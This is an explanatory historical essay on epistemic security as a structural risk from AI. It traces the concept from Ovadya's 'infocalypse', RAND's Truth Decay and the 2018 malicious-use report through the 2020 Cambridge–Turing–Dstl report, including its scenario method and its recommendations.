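# Epistemic security as a structural risk from AI: its rise in 2018–2021, its decline, and what followed

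## What epistemic security and structural risk mean

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes through which its members find things out, tell one another and decide what to believe. The COVID-19 pandemic is the usual example. In 2020 health authorities needed millions of people to change their behaviour quickly and at roughly the same time. Those people were also reading about cures that did not work, unverified treatments and plots to spread the virus. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* explains that people are less likely to act together when they do not share beliefs about what a crisis is or whether the proposed response will work, so the damage went beyond the individuals who believed the misinformation. A shopkeeper who closes for a lockdown loses the day's takings whatever happens, but helps to stop the disease only if most other people stay at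 home too. His decision therefore depends on both what he thinks of the science and what he expects other people to think of it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies events that could end human civilisation. It developed the idea of epistemic security with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence. In the resulting report, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a society epistemically secure if it "reliably averts threats to the processes" by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Elizabeth Seger, a philosopher of science, led the project and has kept writing about the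 subject.

Each of the four processes can fail while the others work, so it helps to take them separately.

Production is the work of finding something out and putting it into a form that others can use. Laboratories, newspapers and police press offices all do it. When they are slow, people rarely wait for their information. After a knife attack in Southport, in north-west England, in the summer of 2024, officials delayed reporting what had happened. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes how invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime, fed incitement against Muslims and migrants, and led to unrest that summer.

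Distribution carries information from the people who have it to the people who need it. In 2019, customers of Metro Bank, a British bank, withdrew their money because of a rumour on WhatsApp that the bank was in trouble. The bank was solvent, but its share price had fallen, and Seger points out that this one true detail was enough to make the rest believable. A correction would have had to spread through the same private chats, where the bank could not post.

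Acquisition is the step at which a person takes in the information, and it can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, a customer with ninety unread emails may miss the water company's notice to boil tap water. Seger and colleagues also use a shorter wording of the definition that omits acquisition and lists only the other three processes. This loses the useful distinction between messages that go unread and messages that were never sent.

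The fourth process is assessment, or working out whether to believe the information. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger asks readers to imagine a text message that warns of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest major city. The news has been full of tension between nuclear powers, so the warning is plausible. But social media is also full of automated accounts that pretend to be people, so the recipient's first thought is that the message may be fake, and there is no way to check. The first three processes have all worked, but the warning is still useless. Seger adds that people short of time rely on shortcuts, such as asking whether many others seem to believe a claim and whether the people close to them do. These shortcuts work well enough most of the time, but anyone with enough automated accounts can make it seem that many people believe a claim.

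Epistemic threats are things that damage these processes, and they can arise without anyone intending harm. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, includes hostile influence operations, but also extreme polarisation and the erosion of trust in expertise. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that does serious harm worldwide.) Her small-scale example of an accidental threat is from London in 2017. Two men shouted at each other on an underground platform at Oxford Circus while the official terrorism threat level was "severe". False reports of gunfire spread on Twitter, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded.

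The 2020 definition concerns how well a society wards off threats, so a society with few newspapers and poor schools could satisfy it as long as nothing made matters worse. In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, Seger (2026) defines the term positively, as a society's collective ability to produce and deal in reliable and trustworthy information. This is closer to what a crisis planner wants to know. Neither definition includes a scale for measuring how secure a given country is. The older definition is still in use. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the social resilience of science, applies it almost unchanged to campaigns against researchers and to politicians' attacks on science.

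### Neighbouring terms

Disinformation is the most familiar of the related ideas and the narrowest. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, sort harmful material by its truth and by the intent behind it. Misinformation is false, whatever the sender meant. Disinformation is false and spread on purpose. Malinformation is true, but someone uses it to cause harm. These are all kinds of content, whereas epistemic security is a property of a society and can fail without any false content. For example, the official delay at Southport left people without information, and the imagined nuclear warning may be accurate.

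This affects what is worth measuring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring civilisation down, treats the quantity of synthetic material as an insufficient measure of harm and recommends looking at the effect on coordination and crisis response. For example, one rumour that causes a bank run may matter more than a million fake images that nobody acts on.

Information integrity is closely related to epistemic security. The Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), an international network of organisations that support journalism, says in its guide *Epistemic security* that information integrity concerns the quality of content, while epistemic security concerns the stability of the system that produces knowledge. The distinction is less clear in policy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, uses the term information integrity but also recommends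 building society's resilience alongside responses to false information. The distinction is still useful because a country can have accurate newspapers but poor epistemic health, for example if half its citizens have stopped believing them.

Cognitive security focuses on the individual mind. Allred and colleagues report that, in its most general sense, it means protecting human thought from manipulation and exploitation, and that most of the term's users are military. The Cognitive Security Research Lab at West Point, the US Army's academy, defines it as maintaining rational decision-making under adversarial conditions. NATO's Allied Command Transformation has a similar concept called cognitive resilience. Researchers have since tried to make the idea measurable. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026) defines it as the degree to which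 people rely on true and constructive information, over other information, when they make judgments and decisions. These definitions all concern how well people reason with the information that reaches them. Even a country whose people reasoned perfectly would be in trouble if nobody produced reliable information.

The state also plays a larger role in cognitive security than in epistemic security. *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a dissertation from York University in Toronto, defines the term as the use of state power against information threats, and examines when a democracy may use that power without treating its citizens as children. Epistemic security raises the same worry because it also uses the loaded word "security". GFMD wants independent oversight and expiry dates for any measures that governments adopt in the name of epistemic security.

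### Misuse, accident and structure

A society can lose epistemic security without anyone trying to undermine it, which connects the idea to an argument about how to classify AI risks.

By early 2019, people who worked on AI policy mostly sorted those risks into misuse, where someone uses an AI system to do harm, and accident, where a system does harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this sorting leaves out a lot. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

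They object that both categories consider only the most immediate cause of harm, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that malfunctioned. Policy then focuses on the same causes, so governments restrict dangerous tools and punish offenders, and engineers make software more reliable and easier to inspect. If the important causes came earlier, these remedies don't address them.

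Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with Europe's railways, which on one prominent account helped to cause the First World War. Armies moved by train on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and they had to mobilise completely or not at all. Even leaders who mainly wanted to defend themselves therefore had a reason to move early, and their neighbours had a reason to fear that they would. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

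Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently, such as a malicious user losing access to the technology or a careless engineer taking more care. If the risk would fall a good deal, misuse or accident describes it well. If the risk would stay about the same, the problem lies in the environment and incentives that everybody faces, which social scientists call structure. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

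AI and structure influence each other. AI could change structure by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might lose that confidence and escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar danger in cyber conflict, where stronger offensive capabilities would put more pressure on states to hack one another's networks pre-emptively. They also suggest that AI might favour the biggest companies, replace workers, and reduce privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

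Structure also shapes what people do with AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was an accident, but better software alone would not have removed the pressure that led engineers to disable the brake.

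Structural risks call for different remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join engineers in AI policy, because those disciplines study how bad outcomes arise even when nobody wants them. They also wanted work on shared norms and institutions, like the work that led to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, since no single company or country can change everyone's incentives.

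### Where epistemic decline belongs

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the information environment only briefly, and they classify it under misuse. Their example is deepfakes, realistic synthetic video, images or audio that someone might use for political disruption or fraud. Their main structural examples are nuclear stability, cyber conflict and markets. So it was unclear from the start whether a decline in a society's shared knowledge is a structural risk.

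Their own test gives mixed results. Removing one spammer would hardly change the quality of online information, because thousands of others face the same low costs and the same rewards, so the problem looks structural. A fake recording released the night before a close election looks more like misuse, because the harm may not occur without the one person who forged it. If the agent is the head of a social network with billions of users, a change in his behaviour might reduce the risk a lot, even though the problem involves everybody. The result depends on which agent one picks and on how large a change in risk one counts as large.

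Other writers quickly adopted the new term, but used it loosely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which appeared five months later, used "structural risks" as a category for harms that do not quite fit narrow definitions of accident and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, instead treated structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much the structural causes of a particular risk matter, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

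The post includes epistemic security among its examples. In its account, language models make mass misinformation cheaper, which gives bad actors more reason to produce it. People then find it harder to trust what they read online, and societies find it harder to coordinate their response to a global crisis. The risk is partly one of misuse because it involves malicious people, but AI contributes by changing their incentives. This is the most convincing of the available answers because it does not treat a mixed process as only one kind of risk.

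People who have to divide up work on AI risk still want categories, but they classify epistemic harms differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places "epistemic erosion" among systemic risks because it may result from many small decisions that each seem rational. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, lists persuasion by bad actors under misuse. It keeps the one-agent test almost intact, defining structural harms as those that a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. It leaves structural risks out of scope because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, resists separating the categories and treats accidents and misuse as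 products of a larger social and technical system, in which AI can reshape trust, power and incentives. He also counts harmful feedback loops as structural risks.

### Existential risk and risk factors

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. This includes a collapse from which civilisation could never recover, but not a terrible war followed by recovery. CSER studies existential risks from many sources, while the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also in Cambridge, concentrates on AI and its consequences for society.

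An existential risk factor is a condition that causes an increase in the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. War between great powers is a standard example. Humanity would probably survive it, but the combatants would have strong reasons to build more destructive weapons and to stop cooperating on other dangers.

The importance of a factor depends on how likely it is and how much it raises the probability of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factor has a 50% chance of arising and would raise the risk of extinction from 1% to 2%. The overall risk is then 1.5%, half a percentage point higher than it would be if the factor could not arise. A factor that kills nobody directly can therefore deserve as much attention as a separate catastrophe with a 0.5% probability.

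"Structural risk" and "risk factor" are easily confused, but the first describes how a harm comes about and the second describes what it leads to. A lone forger who discredited the only vaccine in an exceptionally lethal pandemic would raise the risk of catastrophe, but the risk would not be structural, since stopping that one person would lower it again. AI-driven monopoly would have structural causes but might have no bearing on human survival. For researchers whose main concern was humanity's long-term future, the case for epistemic security depended on showing that its loss is a risk factor, whether or not the loss has structural causes.

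## How the idea formed, 2016–2020

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, and in November the United States elected Donald Trump. False claims circulated during both campaigns. The official Leave campaign toured Britain in a bus whose slogan put the cost of EU membership at £350 million a week, a figure the UK's statistics regulator called misleading. In America, a made-up story that the Pope had endorsed Trump spread widely on Facebook. Employees of a Russian company, the Internet Research Agency, posed as Americans on social media, and Facebook later estimated that their posts might have reached 126 million people.

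Trump's victory depended on fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so even a small effect could have changed the result, but it was much harder to show that falsehoods had any such effect. The worry spread anyway, including among people who worked on AI, although AI had done little in either campaign beyond choosing which posts people saw. People had written the slogan and the fake news and run the Russian accounts, but software might one day do the same work for far less money.

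### Ovadya's infocalypse

A few weeks before the 2016 US election, Aviv Ovadya, an MIT-trained engineer, gave a presentation to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. He warned of an "infocalypse", a crisis in which misleading material would overwhelm people's ability to sort it from the truth. He blamed the big platforms, which made their money from attention and so spread whatever attracted it.

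A *BuzzFeed News* profile in February 2018 brought Ovadya a much larger audience. By then the election had made him look prescient, and he was more worried about what AI would add. A forger might release a convincing video of a leader declaring war, hoping the other side would react before anyone checked. Software might use a person's public posts to identify their friends, then send that person messages in a friend's style. Bots might swamp a legislator's office with letters that seemed to come from a grassroots movement. Ovadya thought that people who saw such fakes every day might eventually stop trying to tell what was real, which he called "reality apathy". This is related to the liar's dividend, the benefit that liars gain once everyone knows that fakes exist.

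Most of this concerned politics and fraud. Ovadya linked it to catastrophic risk in a talk at CSER and CFI in Cambridge. He had given the talk by June 2020, when he offered a shorter version to effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk. The outline, Ovadya's *Avoiding Infocalypse* (2020), starts from "epistemic competence", meaning the ability or desire of people, organisations and governments to make sense of the world. Including "desire" lets the term account for reality apathy, since someone who has given up checking the news may still be able to do it.

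Ovadya argues that epistemic competence is falling and will probably fall further. He says this makes crucial coordination extremely difficult, so countries become less and less likely to act together against catastrophic risks. It also makes events that trigger catastrophes more likely, and individuals less likely to take their own precautions. In a pandemic, for example, governments that disagree about where the disease came from might refuse to share samples, and some of their citizens might refuse the vaccine.

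His subtitle goes further and calls catastrophic risks "inevitable" if competence declines. The argument doesn't support that, because every step only makes something more or less likely. The first step is the weakest. The stories from 2016 show that many people believed false things that year, but showing a decline requires a comparison with an earlier time, and people believed many false things before Facebook.

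### RAND's *Truth Decay*

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, tried to make that comparison. In January 2018 Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich published *Truth Decay*, a book about the shrinking role of facts and analysis in American public life. It described four trends. Americans disagreed more about facts and how to interpret data. Doubts about vaccine safety, for instance, had grown even though the evidence that vaccines were safe had not weakened. Americans also found it harder to tell fact from opinion, opinion and personal experience had gained in volume and influence, and trust in formerly respected sources of information had fallen.

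Kavanagh and Rich then looked for the same trends in the 1880s and 1890s, the 1920s and 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s, and found some of them. The sensational newspapers of the 1890s mixed opinion with fact as freely as cable television does, and trust in government collapsed during the Vietnam War. But Kavanagh and Rich did not find good evidence that disagreement about established facts had grown in those periods, so this trend looked new. The finding is tentative because nobody was polling the public about facts in 1890, and they presented the book as a first exploration.

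The causes Kavanagh and Rich identified were more useful to later work than the history they gave. These causes were ordinary biases in human thinking, changes in how news reaches people, schools with too little time to teach critical thinking, and political polarisation. Propagandists can exploit all four, but none depends on them. The book hardly discusses AI, and the harms that concerned Kavanagh and Rich, political paralysis and citizens withdrawing from public life, are less severe than a global catastrophe.

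### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

The Cambridge researchers started instead by asking what an attacker could do with AI. On 19 and 20 February 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford hosted a workshop on the misuse of AI, organised jointly with CSER and CFI. Miles Brundage of the Oxford institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. They invited specialists in counter-terrorism and law enforcement, and researchers in cybersecurity and AI safety. CSER's *Bad Actors and AI* lists targeted propaganda, automated hacking and autonomous weapons among the topics.

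The report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), appeared a year later. It covered threats to digital, physical and political security, the three headings Avin had used shortly before publication in his talk *Near-term AI security risks*. The section on political security covered surveillance, persuasion and deception. All three had needed a lot of human labour, which had limited their scale. A state that recorded every phone call still needed people to listen, but software could do the listening and pick out the dissidents. AI could also let a campaign send each voter in a marginal district a different message, based on what it knew of that voter's moods and beliefs, and let forgers make realistic video of politicians saying things they had never said.

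Two further scenarios are closer to the idea of epistemic security, because they can do harm even if nobody believes anything false. In one, bots fill a channel with so much noise that people cannot find the real information in it. Brundage and colleagues called this a denial-of-information attack, after denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops working. In the other, someone uses a platform's ranking software to steer people towards some material and away from the rest.

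Brundage and colleagues thought these dangers were greatest in authoritarian states, but they also warned that democracies might lose the ability to sustain truthful public debate. They treated that mainly as a political harm and said little about what else a democracy might then fail to do. The report's scope also excluded unintended damage, which is most of what *Truth Decay* describes.

Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of CSER, were among the 2018 report's 26 authors. Two years later they wrote *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* with four others. Dafoe also worked on the 2018 report and later took up the idea of epistemic security.

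The report gave the Cambridge group an audience in government. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2018) mentions worldwide press coverage and extensive interest from policymakers. Avin later presented the findings to the UK Cabinet Office, the Dutch embassy, an American national laboratory and a workshop in Stockholm on AI and nuclear risk.

### GPT-2 and the fear of synthetic text

Brundage and colleagues had also asked AI researchers to reconsider publishing everything, and suggested trying alternatives such as assessing the risks of some kinds of work before publication or sharing it only with trusted organisations. OpenAI soon tried something similar with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word of a text from about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs, which were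 often plausible whether or not they were true. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam, so it released only a version about a twelfth of the full size.

OpenAI's announcement shared contributors as well as ideas with the 2018 malicious-use report. GovAI's annual report for 2019 credits the announcement to Brundage, by then at both GovAI and OpenAI, and to Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, among others. All three had contributed to the 2018 report.

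OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and meanwhile asked outside researchers to study the risks. A team at Cornell University asked readers to rate the output's credibility, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. The November release therefore made little difference to how convincing the text was, or to what was available, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own replica of the full model in August.

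OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode can't show whether the fear was exaggerated, as some machine-learning researchers had complained from the start, whether the delay gave people time to prepare, or whether misuse went unnoticed because text that passes for human writing is hard to detect. GPT-2 was nevertheless the first prominent case in which fear of synthetic text shaped how a developer released a model.

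It also gave Ovadya and the Cambridge researchers a shared practical problem, which was how researchers should decide what to release. Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone of CFI wrote two papers on this in 2019. One of them, listed in CSER's *Four Month Report* (2020), concerns the conflict between openness and prudence in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya traced disagreements about release partly to differences in people's beliefs and values, so more evidence about a particular model might not resolve them.

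### Manipulation in Dafoe's 2018 agenda

In all of this, synthetic media remained a problem of misuse. Researchers focused on the most extreme risks did not yet treat public knowledge as a separate concern, as an August 2018 agenda for their field shows. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, and named four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: totalitarian rule that nobody could dislodge, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, and competition so intense that everyone has to sacrifice what they care about to keep up.

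Manipulation belongs to the first of these. Dafoe feared that social manipulation, advanced lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors would together shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders. Democracies might then become totalitarian. He also included persuasion, and the mapping and manipulation of social networks, among the superhuman abilities that a leading laboratory might suddenly be able to develop.

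Dafoe's agenda has a section on repression and persuasion and another on advisers and collective action, which together take up less than two of its more than fifty pages. Misinformation and public deliberation have no headings. Dafoe was concerned that a ruler might use AI to control what people think. His four sources of catastrophe did not include a situation in which the public could no longer work out what was true and nobody in particular benefited.

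### The Cambridge workshops

At CSER, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh already thought about catastrophe in a way that left more room for this second possibility. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, which they published with four colleagues in 2018, proposed analysing each catastrophe by the critical systems it would affect, how it would spread around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that would let it happen. Someone applying this scheme to a pandemic has to explain why the response failed as well as where the virus came from. Bad information is an obvious possible reason for that failure, although the paper's published summary does not single it out.

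Avin led the first Epistemic Security Workshop in October 2018. According to CSER, it began a series, organised jointly with the Alan Turing Institute, on how information campaigns and propaganda were changing as machine learning advanced. Avin led two more with the Turing, in November 2018 and January 2019 (CSER, *Six Month Report*, 2019), both before GPT-2 was released.

One of the participants was Eric Drexler, an engineer who became famous in the 1980s for his writing on nanotechnology and later worked on AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he argued that dangerous new technologies would require better ways of settling technical disputes. He proposed "fact forums", in which experts on opposing sides would publicly establish what they agreed on. The idea that a society may mishandle a technology because it cannot establish the facts therefore predates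 the workshops by at least three decades.

The Alan Turing Institute was a partner from the start, through its defence and security programme. Mark Briers, who directed the programme, co-wrote the 2020 report.

Dstl, the defence laboratory, was probably involved almost from the beginning. In the autumn of 2018 CSER reported that five recent expert workshops had helped it to establish or strengthen partnerships with the government of Singapore, Dstl, Munich University, nuclear experts and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Four of these partners match a workshop on the list: one on decision theory in Munich, a series in Singapore, one on the cybersecurity of nuclear weapons, and one on intelligence that opened a series with a laboratory at MIT. The remaining workshop was the first Epistemic Security Workshop, which suggests that it was the one linked to Dstl, although CSER does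 not make the connection itself.

The Cambridge researchers also discussed their ideas with GovAI, but GovAI published little on the subject at the time. Its list of work for 2019 includes research on export controls, technical standards and American public opinion about AI, as well as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on structural risk, but nothing on epistemic security.

After January 2019 the work slowed. CSER had expected to publish the results of its 2018 workshops during 2019, but it did not. CSER's events for April to September 2019 include no further workshop on epistemic security, although its researchers kept up the relevant contacts. In June its executive director, Catherine Rhodes, took part in a Dstl workshop on emerging technologies and national security. Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and a colleague also spent a day with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the UK government's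 advisory body on AI, discussing topics that included misinformation.

On 7 October 2019 Avin updated his colleagues on epistemic security and three other projects: a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, trust in AI development, and the effect of AI on strategic stability. He had started the work on epistemic security, but it was one of several interests, which probably explains some of the delay. Seger, then still a doctoral student, led the project in 2020, and the report came out on 14 October that year.

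One of the report's six scenarios was a global pandemic. The date of the scenario work matters because the participants anticipated the problem only if they invented the scenario before COVID-19. A newsletter by distillations/constellations, *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), dates the scenarios to 2018 and describes a pandemic with speculation about its origin, a great deal of disinformation and extra pressure on health services. The account is second-hand and was written more than seven years later, but it fits the dates of the first workshops.

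There may have been two rounds of workshops. The 2020 project built on an earlier series, and CSER credits the scenarios to workshop participants and to organisers from CSER and Dstl, although it had named the Turing as its partner for the first three workshops. The safest conclusion is that the workshops began in October 2018 and continued until at least January 2019, and that the pandemic scenario probably dates from 2018.

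The subject also broadened between the first workshop and the report. In 2018 Avin and the Turing set out to study information campaigns and propaganda, which are deliberate attempts to deceive. By 2020 *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* covered both "adversaries and blunderers", as well as the scarcity of attention and the formation of closed communities. Ovadya and RAND had already described a decline that could happen without an attacker. The Cambridge researchers now had a framework that could cover both that decline and the deliberate attacks described in the malicious-use report.

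### Who named it

The best evidence on the name's origin is a footnote in an essay Dafoe published in September 2020, a month before the report. The essay, also called *AI Governance*, discusses five ways in which AI might lead to existential catastrophe or make one more likely. One has the heading "Epistemic Security"; Dafoe argued that democracies that deliberate badly would be worse at shaping AI. The footnote to that heading reads: "I believe Shahar Avin coined this term." Some copies of the essay lack the headings, so it is unclear in those copies which term the note refers to.

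Dafoe was in a good position to know. He had written the malicious-use report with Avin, and his own centre had discussed the idea with the Cambridge group. The dates also fit, since Avin was running workshops under that name almost two years before the essay. Still, Dafoe hedged the credit with "I believe". "Epistemic" and "security" are both common words in philosophy, and someone may well have put them together earlier to mean something else, such as how safe a person's beliefs are from error. But the credit to Avin looks sound for the term in its present sense, as something that a whole society can have or lose.

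## The 2020 report by Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and Dstl

The Alan Turing Institute published *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* on 14 October 2020, seven months into the pandemic and three weeks before the US presidential election. Seger, Avin, Briers and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 112-page report with Gavin Pearson and Helena Bacon.

The Turing and Dstl already had a working relationship before the report. In June 2017 the Turing had announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Briers was to run it, and Dstl was to take part. According to Research Professional News' *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership* (2017), the partners planned to concentrate on data science and shared an interest in areas such as privacy, trust and the security of cyberspace. Their work on epistemic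 security went far beyond data science and involved psychology, journalism and arguments about what counts as reliable.

Seger and colleagues wrote mainly for governments. They asked what stops a democracy from making a well-informed decision and acting on it in time. Timing matters because if a country works out how a disease spreads only after most people have caught it, it is too late to use that knowledge.

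### Six imaginary crises

CSER explains that weaknesses in a society's information systems are hard to see in calm times and tend to show up under stress. Seger and colleagues therefore built their work around hypothetical crises.

The workshop participants, professionals with an interest in misinformation, information technology or crisis response, helped the organisers to develop six:

- a global health crisis
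- a character assassination
- a state fake news campaign
- an economic collapse
- xenophobic ethnic cleansing
- "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction

Fake news campaigns, character assassinations and ethnic cleansing all need someone to carry them out. A disease or a financial crash can happen without anyone intending harm, and people can then make it worse by accident. Epistemic babble is a lasting condition with no obvious starting point. It resembles the aftermath of Ovadya's infocalypse, and would make any of the other five crises harder to handle.

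### The health crisis, step by step

The global health crisis scenario is a good one for explaining the method, since most readers have lived through something like it. The walk-through below uses made-up people and rumours to show what each step does.

The participants choose a crisis, then list everyone who affects what the public believes, along with each one's goals. In a pandemic, for example, the health ministry wants people to accept a vaccine, a man selling bleach as a cure wants customers, a foreign government wants to make its rival look incompetent using whatever rumour works, and parents want to know whether to send their children to school.

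Next, the participants draw all these people on one diagram, called a systems map. In the health crisis map that CSER published, red marks adversaries, blue marks the groups trying to mitigate the crisis, and green marks the general public and other interest groups, such as people the disease affects directly. The map also shows how the red and blue groups interfere with each other and influence the green ones.

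The connections matter more than the list of names. Suppose the bleach seller starts a rumour that hospitals are hiding deaths. Frightened people telephone their doctors, who then have less time for patients who are ill, and waiting times grow. The longer waits look like evidence that the hospitals are hiding something, so more people believe the rumour. Someone who only collected false claims would record the rumour but miss the effects that help it spread.

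The participants then look for weak points among both the responders and the adversaries. The ministry, for example, may give all its advice at a daily press conference that people on afternoon shifts never see. The bleach seller needs a company to process his payments and somewhere to advertise, and cutting him off from either may be easier than trying to change his customers' minds.

Participants add interventions to the map in yellow. The ministry might, for example, ask social media companies to remove posts about hidden deaths. Red-teaming helps here, because a participant who takes the adversary's side can anticipate his response. The bleach seller could present screenshots of the deleted posts as proof of a cover-up. The companies' filters might also delete a post by a nurse whose ward really has run out of oxygen.

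Something similar to the nurse's case happened in Wuhan in January 2020, when police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about the new disease. CSER says that silencing important sources, along with inaccurate information, helped reduce trust in health authorities during the pandemic. After seeing the side effect, the participants could drop the deletions, or keep them and give hospital staff a protected way to report shortages.

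### The four themes

Seger and colleagues repeatedly found the same kinds of weakness in different scenarios and grouped them into four themes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test helps to sort them into misuse and structural risk, based on whether the risk would fall much if one agent behaved differently.

One theme is that "adversaries and blunderers" can interfere with decisions more easily than in the past. Adversaries mean to do harm, while blunderers do it by mistake, like a worried aunt who forwards a false cure to forty relatives. A well-funded adversary is a problem of misuse, since stopping him may remove much of the danger. The aunt is part of a structural problem, because forwarding takes almost no effort and millions of other people do it, so persuading her to stop would change very little. Her mistake isn't an accident risk either, since that category covers AI systems that malfunction.

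Scarce attention is the most clearly structural of the four. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Essential messages then fail to reach everyone who needs them, and people who supply information have to trade accuracy against getting noticed. An editor who prefers a dull, accurate headline may lose readers to a rival with an alarming one, and anyone who replaced her would face the same choice.

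The third theme is insular communities, which reject information that challenges their views. Seger and colleagues thought that such communities now form quickly and last, and that strong loyalty within a group drives groups further apart. Parents who met online because they all distrust a vaccine, for example, may grow more certain just by talking to one another. Propagandists can exploit this, so misuse is part of the risk, but the risk is mostly structural because it can arise without them.

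Finally, technologies that produce information or pass it on make individual sources harder to evaluate. A newspaper reader knows which paper she bought, but someone scrolling through a feed sees a headline that an algorithm selected, from an unfamiliar site, posted by an account that may not belong to a person. Forgery is misuse, but the general loss of confidence that follows is structural. It can do damage without any forgery, because a claim that a video is fake can be effective whether or not the video is real. Seger later gave the example of Gabon, where such claims about a video helped to justify a coup.

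### How much of it is about AI

Little of the report is specifically about AI. The six subject keywords in the report's Cambridge library record include misinformation, disinformation and information technology, but not artificial intelligence. Neither the executive summary nor any of the seven recommendations mentions AI by name.

AI is most directly relevant to the theme of sources that are hard to evaluate. CSER illustrates this theme with natural language processing (software that handles human language) and social media recommendation algorithms. Those algorithms also worsen the attention and insularity problems, because many of them learn to show people whatever keeps them looking. Text generators could make an adversary's work cheaper. But the examples of the worried aunt, the alarming headline and the closed group of parents require only phones and cheap publishing, so the problems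 in three of the four themes would exist even without machine learning.

This is unsurprising for work that began in 2018. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, had been available to selected users for only four months when the report appeared. Seger gave much more attention to automated text, deepfakes and recommendation systems when describing epistemic security for a security professionals' magazine at the end of 2022. Readers who know the idea mainly as a worry about AI may therefore be surprised that the original report is about digital media in general.

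### The seven recommendations

Seger and colleagues made seven recommendations, described as areas where more research and resources would probably help. Most therefore begin with "develop", "explore" or "invest", and the concrete examples are suggestions.

The report proposed stronger deterrents against spreading false information. CSER's examples are penalties for people who knowingly spread it and fines for information organisations that skip a minimum level of fact-checking. The penalties would not apply to blunderers, who believe the false information they pass on, but the fines could reach some of them, such as a careless newspaper.

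The report also suggests helping people recognise trustworthy sources, perhaps by certifying some organisations as "epistemically responsible". CSER applies this term to a source that has done all it practicably can to distribute true and well-founded information, so a certified source can still be wrong. The World Health Organization did not advise the general public to wear masks until June 2020, and it would surely have been certified throughout. The people who most need certification may also ignore it. *Below the Surface* cites research in which people accepted someone as a real expert only if that person's conclusions suited their group's values. People might even trust a source less if a government they distrust had certified it.

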